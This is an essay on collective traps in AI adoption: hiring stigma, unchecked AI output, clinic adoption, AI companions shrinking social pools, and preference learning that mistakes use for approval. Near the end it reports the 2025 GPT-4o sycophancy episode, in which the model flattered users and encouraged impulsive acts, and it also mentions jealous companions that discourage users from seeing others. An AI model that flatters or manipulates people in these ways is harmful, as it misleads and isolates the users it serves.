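In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) tested whether people use AI less when others can see it. Almog hired 450 American freelancers to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as "bear" and "bicycle". After each choice, they saw an AI system's suggestion, which was right 85% of the time, and could switch to it. A personnel specialist then scored them, and about 30% would be invited back at double the pay. The specialist saw how many final answers each freelancer got right and, for a randomly chosen two-thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

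Freelancers whose switching was visible switched on 26.2% of images, compared with 30.5% for the others, and were less accurate (76.4% versus 79.1%). They switched less even though they knew the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI. Telling them that the specialist already knew of their good track record made no difference.

Their fears may have been justified. Almog later paid some of the freelancers to pick the colleagues who would be most accurate next time. They marked a colleague down slightly more for three extra switches than for one wrong answer.

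A simple rule from Almog's model explains how visible AI use can lower accuracy. If the AI is right with probability κ, a worker who wants to be accurate should switch whenever their confidence in their own answer is below κ. If the evaluator penalises reliance on AI, the worker switches only when that confidence is below

κ − λ

where λ is the size of the penalty, measured in accuracy. Suppose κ is 85% and λ is 15 points. A worker who is 75% sure then keeps their own answer, although the AI's is more likely to be right. If the employer rewards AI use instead, λ is negative. With λ at −10 points, a worker who is 90% sure gives up a better answer for the AI's. Leaderboards and embarrassment push people in opposite directions, but both can make their work worse.

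The freelancers seem to have been caught in a competition to use less AI. The number of places was roughly fixed, so anyone who improved their chances by switching less lowered everyone else's, and the group as a whole made more mistakes.

The stigma might fade as AI becomes normal. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked 245 people in Britain to imagine being new at a consulting firm. Participants read that either their colleagues or their boss usually relied on one source of advice, which was an AI tool in some versions and a senior analyst in others. They then read which of the two they had used themselves and that the client was unhappy with the result, and rated their regret on a five-point scale.

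Where asking the analyst was normal, people who had used AI regretted their choice 1.14 points more than people who had asked the analyst. Where using AI was normal, the difference was about 0.62 points. Whether the example came from colleagues or the boss made no significant difference.

The spread of AI reduced regret among people who used it but hardly changed regret among those who did not. By this measure, wider use made AI easier to use without making it much harder to avoid. However, the job was imaginary, nobody could lose a promotion, and participants reported how they would feel, not what they would do.

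### Work that nobody checks

Colleagues may also have to repair poor AI output. Imas cites three trials with nearly 5,000 software developers, in which those with AI completed 26% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). But the success rate of builds, which turn code into runnable programs, fell by 5.5 percentage points. Counting pull requests leaves out the time colleagues spend reviewing and fixing them.

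Suppose AI saves a developer an hour on a piece of code, but a colleague then spends an hour and a half repairing it. If only one developer uses AI, that developer gains an hour. If everyone does, each saves an hour but loses an hour and a half to repairs. A developer who abstains while the others use AI still loses the hour and a half. Each developer therefore does better by using AI, whatever the others do, but all end up half an hour worse off than if nobody had used it. The same happens in the strong-lead class, although here nobody is competing for rank. A trial that timed only the people writing the code would show a saving of an hour.

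*Coordinated Shirking in Technology Adoption* (Tenev, 2025) shows how a whole company could stop checking a tool because it is so popular. In the model, workers should test a new tool before relying on it, but testing takes effort. The manager cannot see who has tested the tool and can only fire people whose work fails.

Suppose a worker produces 100 without the tool, 150 with it if it is good, and nothing with it if it is bad. The tool has a 90% chance of being good. Testing it costs the worker 2.7 and gives the wrong answer one time in ten. The company pays a bonus of 10 for using the tool, and keeping the job is worth 100 to the worker. Testing reduces the worker's chance of producing nothing from 10% to 1%, but it also loses the worker 1.8 in bonuses on average, because workers who test sometimes decide against the tool. Workers will therefore test only if the company would fire at least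 half of those who produce nothing.

If the tool suits 20 employees, the company can credibly threaten to replace ten, but if it suits 800, the company would have to replace 400, which may cost too much. The employees know this, so none of them test it. Even someone who discovers the tool is bad will keep using it, because they are certain to get the bonus and don't risk being fired.

The problem in this trap is failing to check the tool, not using it. With these numbers, untested use produces an average of 135 per worker, less than the 139.5 from tested use but much better than the 100 without the tool. If the tool had only a 60% chance of being good, untested use would produce 90, and the company would do better without it.

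Tenev suggests paying people for results, or announcing that the most senior person in any group that fails will be dismissed first. That person would then test the tool, which would put the next most senior person at risk, and so on. It would be simpler for one person to test the tool and tell everyone else what they found. This should work for a program that a whole company uses in the same way, but less well when each employee asks AI different questions.

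Hila (2026) argues in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that people who find AI reliable enough sensibly stop checking its everyday answers, and that if everybody does so, shared standards of accuracy decline. Suppose ten colleagues rely on one another's reports. Checking a report takes its writer two hours and saves the group three hours in total, or 18 minutes each. Each writer saves time by not checking, but if nobody checks, each saves two hours of checking and loses three hours to unchecked reports.

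Hila also uses the economist Thomas Schelling's work on tipping points to explain how such habits spread. Suppose one colleague stops checking regardless of the others, a second stops once one person has, a third once two have, and so on. Soon nobody checks. But if the second colleague waited for two others to stop, only the first would stop. Two very similar offices can therefore develop opposite habits. Hila recommends that institutions set rules for checking, since people acting alone have little reason to keep checking. The argument is theoretical, with no data on how often people check, and it matters less where checking is quick, as when programmers can run a test.

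### When too few people adopt fully

A group can also get stuck using AI too little. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) models AI tools that transcribe doctors' consultations and write their notes. A doctor can use such a tool just to save time on paperwork, which is partial adoption. Full adoption means reorganising appointments around the tool so that the clinic can see more patients. That works only if enough doctors do it, because booking systems and support staff have to change too.

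Suppose partial adoption gives a doctor a benefit of 3 and a burden of 1, for a net gain of 2. Full adoption gives a direct benefit of 2 and a burden of 4, plus a share of the clinic's improvement worth up to 8. A doctor who adopts fully while few others do gets about −2, but if everyone adopts fully, each gets about 6. Nobody wants to go first, so the doctors can all stay at partial adoption, with a net gain of 2 each.

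To find the tipping point, suppose half of the clinic's improvement appears when effective adoption reaches 60%, and each partial adopter counts as a quarter of a full one. Full adoption then becomes the better choice once about 47% of doctors have chosen it. The clinic needs enough doctors to start using AI fully, whereas the weak-lead class needed enough people to stop using it.

Doctors also have to trust the hospital to share the gains. If they expect to receive at most 4 from the clinic's improvement instead of 8, full adoption by everyone gives each of them only 2, which is no better than partial adoption. A doctor who suspects that saved time will mean more patients has good reason to hide it. The South Korean workers may have been doing something similar when they kept their saved time as leisure. An employer that raises targets too quickly could therefore get less useful AI adoption.

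The parameters in Ercole's model are not based on data, so the model cannot show how often this happens. It also assumes that full adoption would improve the clinic, and a hospital would need to test that assumption before pressing doctors to reorganise their work.

### Trials that would show who gains

A good workplace trial would measure output, hours and pay for the same people. A company could give AI to randomly chosen teams and promise half of them that their targets would stay fixed for a year. If the teams with fixed targets worked less while the others worked as long as before and produced more, the others would be using the time AI saved to meet higher targets. The company should also record how long people spend fixing colleagues' work, and count output only once a customer or colleague has accepted it.

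The company could measure the harm to non-users by giving AI to a fifth of the people on some teams and four-fifths on others, then comparing the people without it. If their hours rose or their ratings fell more on the teams with more AI users, their colleagues' use would be hurting them. The researchers could also ask each team the joint-shutdown question.

A trial at one company would not show the effects of competition between companies. If every support firm adopted AI, prices might fall and customers might receive most of the gain, even if the first firm to adopt it had raised wages. Measuring this would require records of prices, pay and hours across a whole industry, ideally one where some regions or firms got AI much earlier than others for reasons unrelated to how well they were doing.

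## Whether AI companions make human company harder to find

Someone who spends the evening talking to an AI companion is not free to see a friend. If many people do this, those who would rather have human company find fewer people to ask, and some of them may settle for an AI companion too. Companion users gain nothing from a friend's loneliness, whereas a student who drafts an essay with AI may push a classmate down the grading curve. Non-users would lose in much the same way as programmers who stay on a question-and-answer forum when others leave for a chatbot.

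### How the pool could shrink

Suppose ten people live in a village, and an evening with a friend is worth 10 to each of them. The chance of finding somebody free is the share of the ten who are not with a companion that evening. If two stay in, the chance is 80%, so looking for company is worth 8 on average. The villagers differ only in how much they enjoy a companion. (The numbers are invented.)

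| Villagers | Value of an evening with a companion | Value of looking for company when they decide | Change compared with a village without companions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two who find company tiring | 11 | 10 | +1 each |
| Two more | 8.5 | 8 | −1.5 each |
| Three more | 7 | 6 | −3 each |
| The last three | 4 | 3 | −6 each |

The two who find company tiring stay in first. Their absence makes looking for company just unattractive enough that the next two stay in as well, and so on until nobody goes out. The first two have then gained 1 each, while the other eight have lost a total of 30.

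A small difference in how much people value a companion can prevent the collapse. If the second pair valued one at 7.5 instead of 8.5, they would keep going out, and so would everyone after them. The eight people still going out would each get 8 instead of 10.

In the original village, the eight could not bring back their evenings together just by agreeing to go out again. With the first two still at home, looking for company would be worth only 8, so the second pair would return to their AI companions and the others would follow. To prevent this, the village would have to offer the first two something they enjoyed more than staying in.

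People can also rearrange their plans. If two of four friends stay in, the other two can still see each other. But a five-a-side football match needs ten players, so if one stays at home, the other nine may not be able to play. The number of people available should therefore matter most in small schools, villages and clubs, and least in large cities, where people can easily find someone else.

This is separate from the harm a companion may do to its own user. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had about 2,000 British adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers saw signs of dependence in 23% of them, who grew sadder about conversations ending while finding the AI less likeable and engaging. Dependence, like addiction, is part of a collective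 trap only if other people lose something too.

The pool shrinks as it does in the village only if many people use companions and spend less time with other people as a result. Those other people must then fail to find other company, and some of them must turn to companions because of it.

### How many people use AI for company

Survey figures vary widely, mostly because the surveys measure different things. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reported that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and that over half used them at least a few times a month. But the survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters". Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) pointed out that this included ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them that way. Only about a third of teenagers had used companions for social interaction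 and relationships, a category that included role-play and conversation practice.

A few months later, Pew Research Center asked teenagers about particular uses of chatbots and got much lower figures. The best American source on adults is a Pew survey from February 2026. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports the results, and *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) breaks them down by age. Kirk and colleagues also asked their British participants about companionship before the experiment began.

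| Group | Use of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American teenagers, autumn 2025 | Have had casual conversations | 16% |
| American teenagers, autumn 2025 | Have sought emotional support or advice | 12% |
| American adults, February 2026 | Ever use it for companionship | 4% |
| American adults under 30, February 2026 | Ever use it for companionship | 7% |
| American adults under 30, February 2026 | Ever use it for emotional support or advice | 20% |
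| British adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support, weekly | 8% |
| British adults | The same, daily | 4% |

These numbers are too small to make company much harder to find in most places. If 4% of adults used AI for company every day, and each of them spent a third less time with friends as a result, everyone else would lose about one in 75 of their evenings with friends, even if they saw no one else instead. In a school class where 30% of students did the same, the others would lose one evening in ten, which they might well notice.

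Teenagers do not seem to have replaced their friends with AI companions. Eighty percent told Common Sense Media that they put real friendships first. Michael Robb, the organisation's head of research, said in Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025) that teenagers used companions for entertainment and out of curiosity, and still spent more time with real friends.

### Whether AI takes time from other people

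The best-known trial on this subject provides less evidence about it than people often assume. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Every group used a chatbot, and the researchers did not assign how long people talked beyond the daily minimum.

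People who chatted for longer ended the month lonelier and socialising less, after the researchers accounted for how lonely they were and how much they socialised at the start. This is only a correlation, since someone whose friends are away that month could have more time for ChatGPT and fewer people to see. Loneliness and socialising also fell slightly across the whole sample, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

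Even the effects of voice are doubtful. The March 2025 version of the paper reported that voice users were less lonely than text users who chatted for the same length of time. But voice also made people talk longer. Six minutes a day was typical for people who spoke to ChatGPT, but only unusually keen users typed to it for that long, so the comparison was no longer between similar people. In another version of the summary, Fang and colleagues reported no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions. The trial therefore leaves open whether chatbots replace human contact. It was also unlikely to detect much replacement, because participants used the chatbot for an average of only about five minutes a day.

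Shorter experiments have found that companions ease loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues compared 15 minutes with a chatbot to 15 minutes of texting with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 with the stranger, and it rose among people who did nothing. In a second experiment, a companion reduced loneliness over a week. But the researchers told everyone in the 15-minute experiment not to do anything else social, so it could not test whether people with a companion would call a friend less often.

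UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial in which 296 new university students texted a randomly chosen student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, notes that the student pairs had first met briefly in person, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The meeting and any lack of memory in the chatbot could have favoured the human partner. Still, each conversation between students gave company to two people, compared with at most one for each chatbot conversation.

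Making an AI friendlier seems to change what people want more than what they do. In the British trial, Kirk and colleagues had people talk to AI that either tried to form a relationship with them or avoided one. After four weeks, the two groups did not differ detectably in a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. People who had talked to the friendlier AI were more interested in future AI companionship, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale.

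*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Those who discussed personal matters with an AI that agreed with them rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who had a neutral AI. They did not spend less time with other people. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to the agreeable AI were more likely to feel they had discussed their problem enough, and expected a friend or relative to take more effort to understand them. Such feelings could eventually lead people to see less of their friends, but three weeks may be too short for that to happen.

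### What happened when people gave up AI

The strongest evidence that AI use displaces time with other people comes from a trial in which hardly anyone used AI mainly for company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, 84% of them most often for productivity. They paid half to avoid AI assistants for two weeks and the other half to avoid them for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent messages to ChatGPT from any device.

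Participants who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by a tenth of a standard deviation. They also saw more people in person and felt more socially supported. Their time spent socialising rose too. The average difference could be due to chance, but it grew over the two weeks. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the trial ended. About 8% of those who described how their social lives had changed said they had turned to people for things they would have asked AI, such as a recipe or ideas for work.

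The effects are small, and there are reasons to interpret them cautiously. Participants knew what they had been asked to give up, and they reported their own loneliness and social contact. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group, though Zhao and colleagues found similar results when they adjusted for this. The study excluded people who would not accept $40 a week to give up AI, so the sample leaves out those who value it most.

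The result is mixed evidence for the shrinking pool. It suggests that AI displaces some human contact, even when people use it for recipes and spreadsheets. But the participants found more company after giving up AI, even though most people around them could go on using it. In the village where everybody stays in, a person who goes out alone finds nobody, and American ChatGPT users in the summer of 2026 were clearly not in that position. If they were lonelier with AI than without it, most of them could have done something about it on their own, so their situation looks more like a habit than a collective trap.

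The loss of small requests for help may also matter less to other people than to the person asking. A colleague who no longer gets questions about spreadsheets loses a few conversations but is also interrupted less often.

Studies of people who use AI specifically for company have found the same pattern but have not been able to show its cause. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with their companions spent less time with people in person. But the researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether that time had fallen.

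Loneliness probably also leads people to companions. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a study in which lonelier people used chatbots more for company four months later, and people who used them more for company were lonelier four months later. With a broader measure of social connection, the study found only the first link. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes interviews with 18 companion users, who often said they had turned to AI during loneliness, grief or a breakup. A breakup reduces the time a person spends with others even if they never use a companion.

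### The people left without company

No published study seems to have measured whether people who do not use AI companions find human company harder to get when others around them do. The whole argument depends on this effect, but so far only reasoning supports it. Zhang and colleagues reason that when a user turns from friends and family to a companion, those friends and family also lose opportunities for support and shared experiences. They present this as a possible implication of their findings and did not test it.

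Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, also consider harm to people other than the user, such as when a jealous companion discourages its user from seeing others. They also suggest that if companions become common, people will influence one another less, even through friends of friends. They describe their causal claims as speculative, and they judge harm partly by asking whether a better-designed companion would have avoided it. A better design would help with jealousy but would not necessarily stop human company from becoming harder to find, because a companion that is kind, honest and good at conversation can keep someone at home just as well as a jealous one.

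Trends in social life cannot show whether AI companions make human company harder to find. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* cites a study in which Americans' average time with friends fell from an hour a day in 2003 to 20 minutes in 2020. That decline came before ChatGPT, and 2020 was a pandemic year. If time with friends has fallen further since then, AI companions are only one of many possible causes.

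### People with nobody to see

AI companions may mostly attract people who would otherwise have been alone. If so, their use does little to reduce the company available to others. A night-shift worker who talks to a companion at four in the morning, for example, would have few people to see at that hour anyway. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) cites studies in which companions made people feel less isolated, especially those with few contacts or with social anxiety.

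Other evidence suggests that companions may serve this group less well. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports that among more than 1,000 Character.AI users, people with small social networks who used it to make virtual friends had poor well-being. That could be because people who are already struggling use it most. The trial with new students is a bigger problem for this defence, because it suggests that two people with nobody to see could help each other. If each has a companion instead, they may never meet, and so would not find out that they could have helped each other.

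AI companions could also increase the number of people looking for human company, if people use them to practise socialising. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 40% of children aged 9 to 17 who used AI had practised conversations or social skills with it, and the figure was higher among those who felt lonely. The American Institute for Boys and Men's *Synthetic companions, real risks* argues that companions can help boys rehearse difficult conversations, but says the evidence is strongest for short, structured and temporary support. A shy teenager who practises for a month and then joins a club makes it better for the other members, but they gain nothing if the teenager stays at home practising for three years. The surveys do not show which is more common.

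Disapproval may limit the use of AI companions before the pool of people available for company shrinks much. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that more Americans think chatbots mostly hurt these users than think they mostly help, by 39% to 19% according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*. This belief probably makes some users reluctant to admit to having a companion and some other people reluctant to try one, even if those who hold it don't look down on users.

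The protection that embarrassment provides could weaken if companions became common. In the experiment with an imaginary consulting firm, people felt less regret about using AI when their colleagues used it too. If the same is true of companions, each new user would make the next one less embarrassed, and use could rise quickly even if nobody's friends had become harder to reach. Some people may be hiding their use, in which case the survey figures are too low.

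### Studies of friends and schools

Researchers could test whether AI companions make human company harder to find by repeating the trial in which people gave up AI and also surveying the participants' friends. Suppose participants spend two more hours a week with friends after giving up AI. If those friends also have two more hours of company in total, AI had been reducing the amount of company available. If the friends are only seeing the participants instead of other people, their total stays the same, and AI had not been reducing it. The trial would need to include people who use AI for company, because the argument is about them.

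A larger study could compare schools or towns where the use of companions differs for reasons unrelated to people's social lives. For example, a phone company might give its customers a free companion, and have more customers in some towns only because it built masts there first. An age limit that applied in one state but not in its neighbour would offer another comparison. Researchers would study only people who do not use companions, and ask how many friends they have to contact before finding one who is free, how often clubs cancel meetings for lack of members, and how many hours they spend alone. They would need many towns or schools, because two schools give only one comparison, even with a thousand students.

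To test the last step, researchers would return a year later and check whether people who had found it harder to get company were more likely to have started using an AI companion. They could also ask companion users at each school the joint-shutdown question. Those who use a companion mainly because their friends are busy with theirs might pay for everyone to stop.

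## What a system that learns preferences from AI use would get wrong

Preference learning infers what people want from their choices, ratings or behaviour, and AI companies use it to train their models. In a collective trap, it can give the wrong answer even if every user chooses sensibly. For example, someone who loves talking to an AI companion and someone whose friends are all busy with their own AI companions may both open the app every evening. A company that knew only how often they came back would conclude that they liked it equally.

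### How companies learn from use

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. A model first learns to imitate good answers. It then writes answers to many prompts, which OpenAI scores. OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score depends partly on whether an answer is correct and safe, and whether users like it. Before a full release, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and their patterns of use.

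In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) mention several possible signs of satisfaction, such as whether a person continues the conversation or comes back the next day. They chose the heart emoji that people can attach to an answer. Only about one answer in 1,000 gets a heart, but new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Return visits are harder to train on because they are difficult to link to any particular answer.

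Another Meta team explicitly aimed to increase engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team relied mainly on trained annotators' choices between answers, because ordinary users' behaviour was too noisy. In seven-day A/B tests, the best versions raised a measure of how regularly people used the characters by up to 8.8%, and a measure of how much active users used them by up to 19.4%.

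The Decoder, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates became the key measures of ChatGPT's success. A company makes a fairly modest inference when it uses such figures to choose between two versions of a chatbot, but a much bigger one if it concludes from them that people are better off because the chatbot exists.

### The standard choice model

Nie and colleagues trained their system with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that is standard in preference learning. Each answer gets a score, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

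1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices people made.

The same formula can describe the choice between using AI and not using it. If v is the net value of using it, the probability of use is

1 / (1 + e^−v)

Researchers can also work backwards. If 95% of a class uses AI, v must be about 2.9.

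The probability of choosing an option depends only on the difference between the two options' values, so values of 5 and 2 predict the same choices as 0 and −3. Researchers therefore usually set the value of not using a product to zero. This is harmless for most products, because someone who doesn't buy a new toaster is no worse off when the neighbours buy one.

### The non-user cost counted as a benefit

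A student who doesn't use AI may well be worse off because classmates do. In the classroom model, the gain from using AI is b + p + (q − p)s, where s is the share of classmates who use it. This gain approaches b + q as s approaches 1. A system that set the value of abstaining to zero would then value AI at b + q for each student, although universal use is worth only b. It would be counting q, the loss to a non-user when all classmates use AI, as a benefit.

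Suppose 95% of the strong-lead class uses AI (b = −3, p = 4, q = 6). Each user is at −2.8 and each abstainer is at −5.7, so the system infers that using AI is worth 2.9 to each student. This difference correctly predicts the students' choices, but the system mistakes the users' loss for a benefit. Estimates of consumer surplus have the same problem when they are based on asking people how much they would accept to give up AI while everyone else keeps using it.

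The error grows as abstaining becomes more painful. If q rose from 6 to 10 and nothing else changed, the inferred value of AI under universal use would rise from 3 to 7, but no user would be better off. A company that trained its products to increase this number could succeed by making them more useful, or by making life harder for people without them. An agent that books every good restaurant table as soon as it opens up would help its users somewhat, but would also make it harder for people without the agent to get a table.

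The people who lose most may also be missing from the data. People who abstain write no prompts and give no ratings, so a system that learned only from users' feedback would have no record of the student at −5.7.

### Two classes that behave identically

Researchers could better predict which students will use AI by studying classes with different shares of AI users, including some where few students use it. But they still would not know whether universal use is good.

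We can compare the strong-lead class with a useful-tool class, in which b is 1, p is 0 and q is 2. Here a chatbot explains the readings well and gives nobody a lead. But as more students rely on it, the instructor holds fewer office hours, so students without AI lose some of the help they used to get.

| Peer share | Strong-lead class: user | Strong-lead class: abstainer | Useful-tool class: user | Useful-tool class: abstainer | Gain from using AI, both classes |
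|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | −1 | −3 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| 100% | −3 | −6 | +1 | −2 | 3 |

The gain from using AI is 1 + 2s in both classes, so students in both make the same choices at any given peer share. A researcher could vary the peer share and predict demand correctly each time without learning whether students end up at −3 or +1 when everyone uses AI.

The students' choices determine only two quantities, but the model has three unknowns. The first quantity is the gain to the first user, b + p, which is 1 in both classes. The second is how fast the gain rises as others adopt, q − p, which is 2. The choices don't determine how much of the first user's gain is a lead over classmates. Universal use benefits the students if that lead is less than 1 and harms them if it is more than 1.

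*Demand and Welfare Analysis in Discrete Choice Models with Social Interactions* (Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya, 2019) shows that this problem is general. Its example is mosquito nets in rural Kenya. A household may be more likely to buy a net when its neighbours do because it wants to fit in, or because it fears that mosquitoes will move from protected homes to unprotected ones. Purchases could look the same either way, but a subsidy that persuades more neighbours to buy nets harms the health of households without one only if the mosquitoes move. Using data from a pricing experiment, the economists found that the overall effect of a hypothetical subsidy could be positive or negative.

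Extra assumptions would let the system put a value on universal use, but the value depends on which assumption it makes. Suppose again that the gain from using AI is 1 + 2s. If classmates' use affects only abstainers, universal use is worth 1. If it affects only users, as in a pure network effect, universal use is worth 3. If it helps users as much as it hurts abstainers, universal use is worth 2. Bhattacharya and colleagues discuss assumptions like these and point out that they are untestable. None of them fits the strong-lead class, where classmates' use hurts both users and abstainers.

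A/B tests, as companies usually run them, do not solve the problem either. Nie and colleagues randomly assigned individual people to the new version or the current one, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. Suppose a company tests a better essay-writing model on ten students in a course of 100, where grades depend on rank. Each of the ten moves up nine places and the other 90 fall one place on average, so the test shows an advantage of ten places. But if the company then gives the new model to all 100 students and it helps them equally, the ranking returns to what it was before the test.

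### What a rating of one answer can show

Feedback on a single answer may still be sound when adoption is a trap. A student who feels forced to use a chatbot still prefers a correct explanation of a proof to a wrong one. Any harm from classmates' AI use is the same whichever answer the chatbot gives, so it doesn't affect the comparison. This is a good defence of much of what companies do with ratings, since they mostly use them to choose between answers.

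The defence fails when one answer puts the student further ahead of classmates than the other. Suppose a chatbot can respond to an essay assignment with questions about the student's argument, which have a lasting value of 1, or with a finished draft, which has a lasting value of −1. A student who gets a draft also gains 3 in rank over classmates who got questions, and a student who gets questions loses 3 to classmates who got drafts.

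The student prefers the draft whether the classmates get questions (2 rather than 1) or drafts (−1 rather than −2). A model trained on these preferences would learn to write drafts for everyone, leaving each student at −1 when all could have had 1, even though the ratings accurately reflected what each student wanted in the circumstances.

Companies could therefore trust ratings more for some requests than for others. A user's preference between two ways to fix a dishwasher is probably some evidence of which is better, but a preference between two cover letters may only show which one is more likely to beat other people's.

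### More use and less approval among the young

Use is a poor measure of approval among young Americans, whose use of AI has held steady or risen while their opinion of it has worsened. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) shows chatbot use rising among adults under 30. Gallup's *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs* (2026), based on a survey of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29, found steady weekly use but worsening feelings about AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from a separate survey with Bentley University, found that young adults increasingly think AI does more harm than good.

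| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ever use chatbots, ages 18 to 29 (Pew) | 55% (2024) | 66% |
| Use generative AI at least weekly, ages 14 to 29 (Gallup) | About the same (2025) | 51% |
| Excited about AI, ages 14 to 29 (Gallup) | 36% (2025) | 22% |
| Angry about AI, ages 14 to 29 (Gallup) | 22% (2025) | 31% |
| Think AI does more harm than good, ages 18 to 29 (Gallup) | 27% (2024), 36% (2025) | 47% |

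Pew changed its question between the two surveys, but this probably doesn't explain the rise. In 2024, it asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, which would include someone who had tried one once.

Young adults are also more pessimistic than optimistic about their own future with AI. In Pew's survey, 37% of those under 30 expected AI to affect them personally for the worse over the next 20 years, and 20% for the better. For society, the figures were 48% and 14%.

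We would expect this if many young people were in a trap, but there are other explanations. One is that the users and the critics are partly different people. Fifty-nine percent of those who never used AI told Gallup they were angry about it, compared with 18% of daily users. Those who never used it were 19% of respondents but about a third of all the angry ones, and they are not in a trap themselves.

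However, the mood also changed among daily users. Their excitement fell by 18 percentage points in a year, although their anger did not change significantly.

Worries about jobs and distrust of companies may explain much of the rest. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75%, and the share who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%. Stewart and Tanner (2026), in *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z’s trust in AI*, see the backlash as part of a decade-long decline in young people's trust in technology and social media companies.

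Many users report private benefits. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 30% of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. About half of adults used chatbots, so roughly six in ten users thought chatbots made them more productive. People in a collective trap could truthfully say the same, because they would be comparing their work with what they could do if they alone went without AI.

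None of these surveys asked young people whether they would stop using AI if everyone else did, so they cannot show how many are in a trap. But they show the danger of inferring approval from use. A system that recorded only how often young Americans used AI would have inferred steady or growing approval, while the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose by 20 points in two years.

### Errors about what is good for oneself

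Preference learning can also fail without a collective trap, because people sometimes like things that are bad for them whether or not anyone else uses them. The best-documented failures are of this kind.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in A/B tests seemed to like it.

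In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The *New York Times* later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It found, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but was overruled when tests showed that users kept coming back. The Star's reprint of the investigation, *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), says that one of the first warnings came in March, when OpenAI's leaders received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Those people would presumably have rated ChatGPT highly, so their ratings would not have revealed the problem.

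Some users who remained devoted to GPT-4o protested when OpenAI set its retirement for 13 February 2026, partly because they found its successor cold. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be about 100,000 people. The protests are good evidence of how much these users wanted the model, but much weaker evidence of whether it was good for them.

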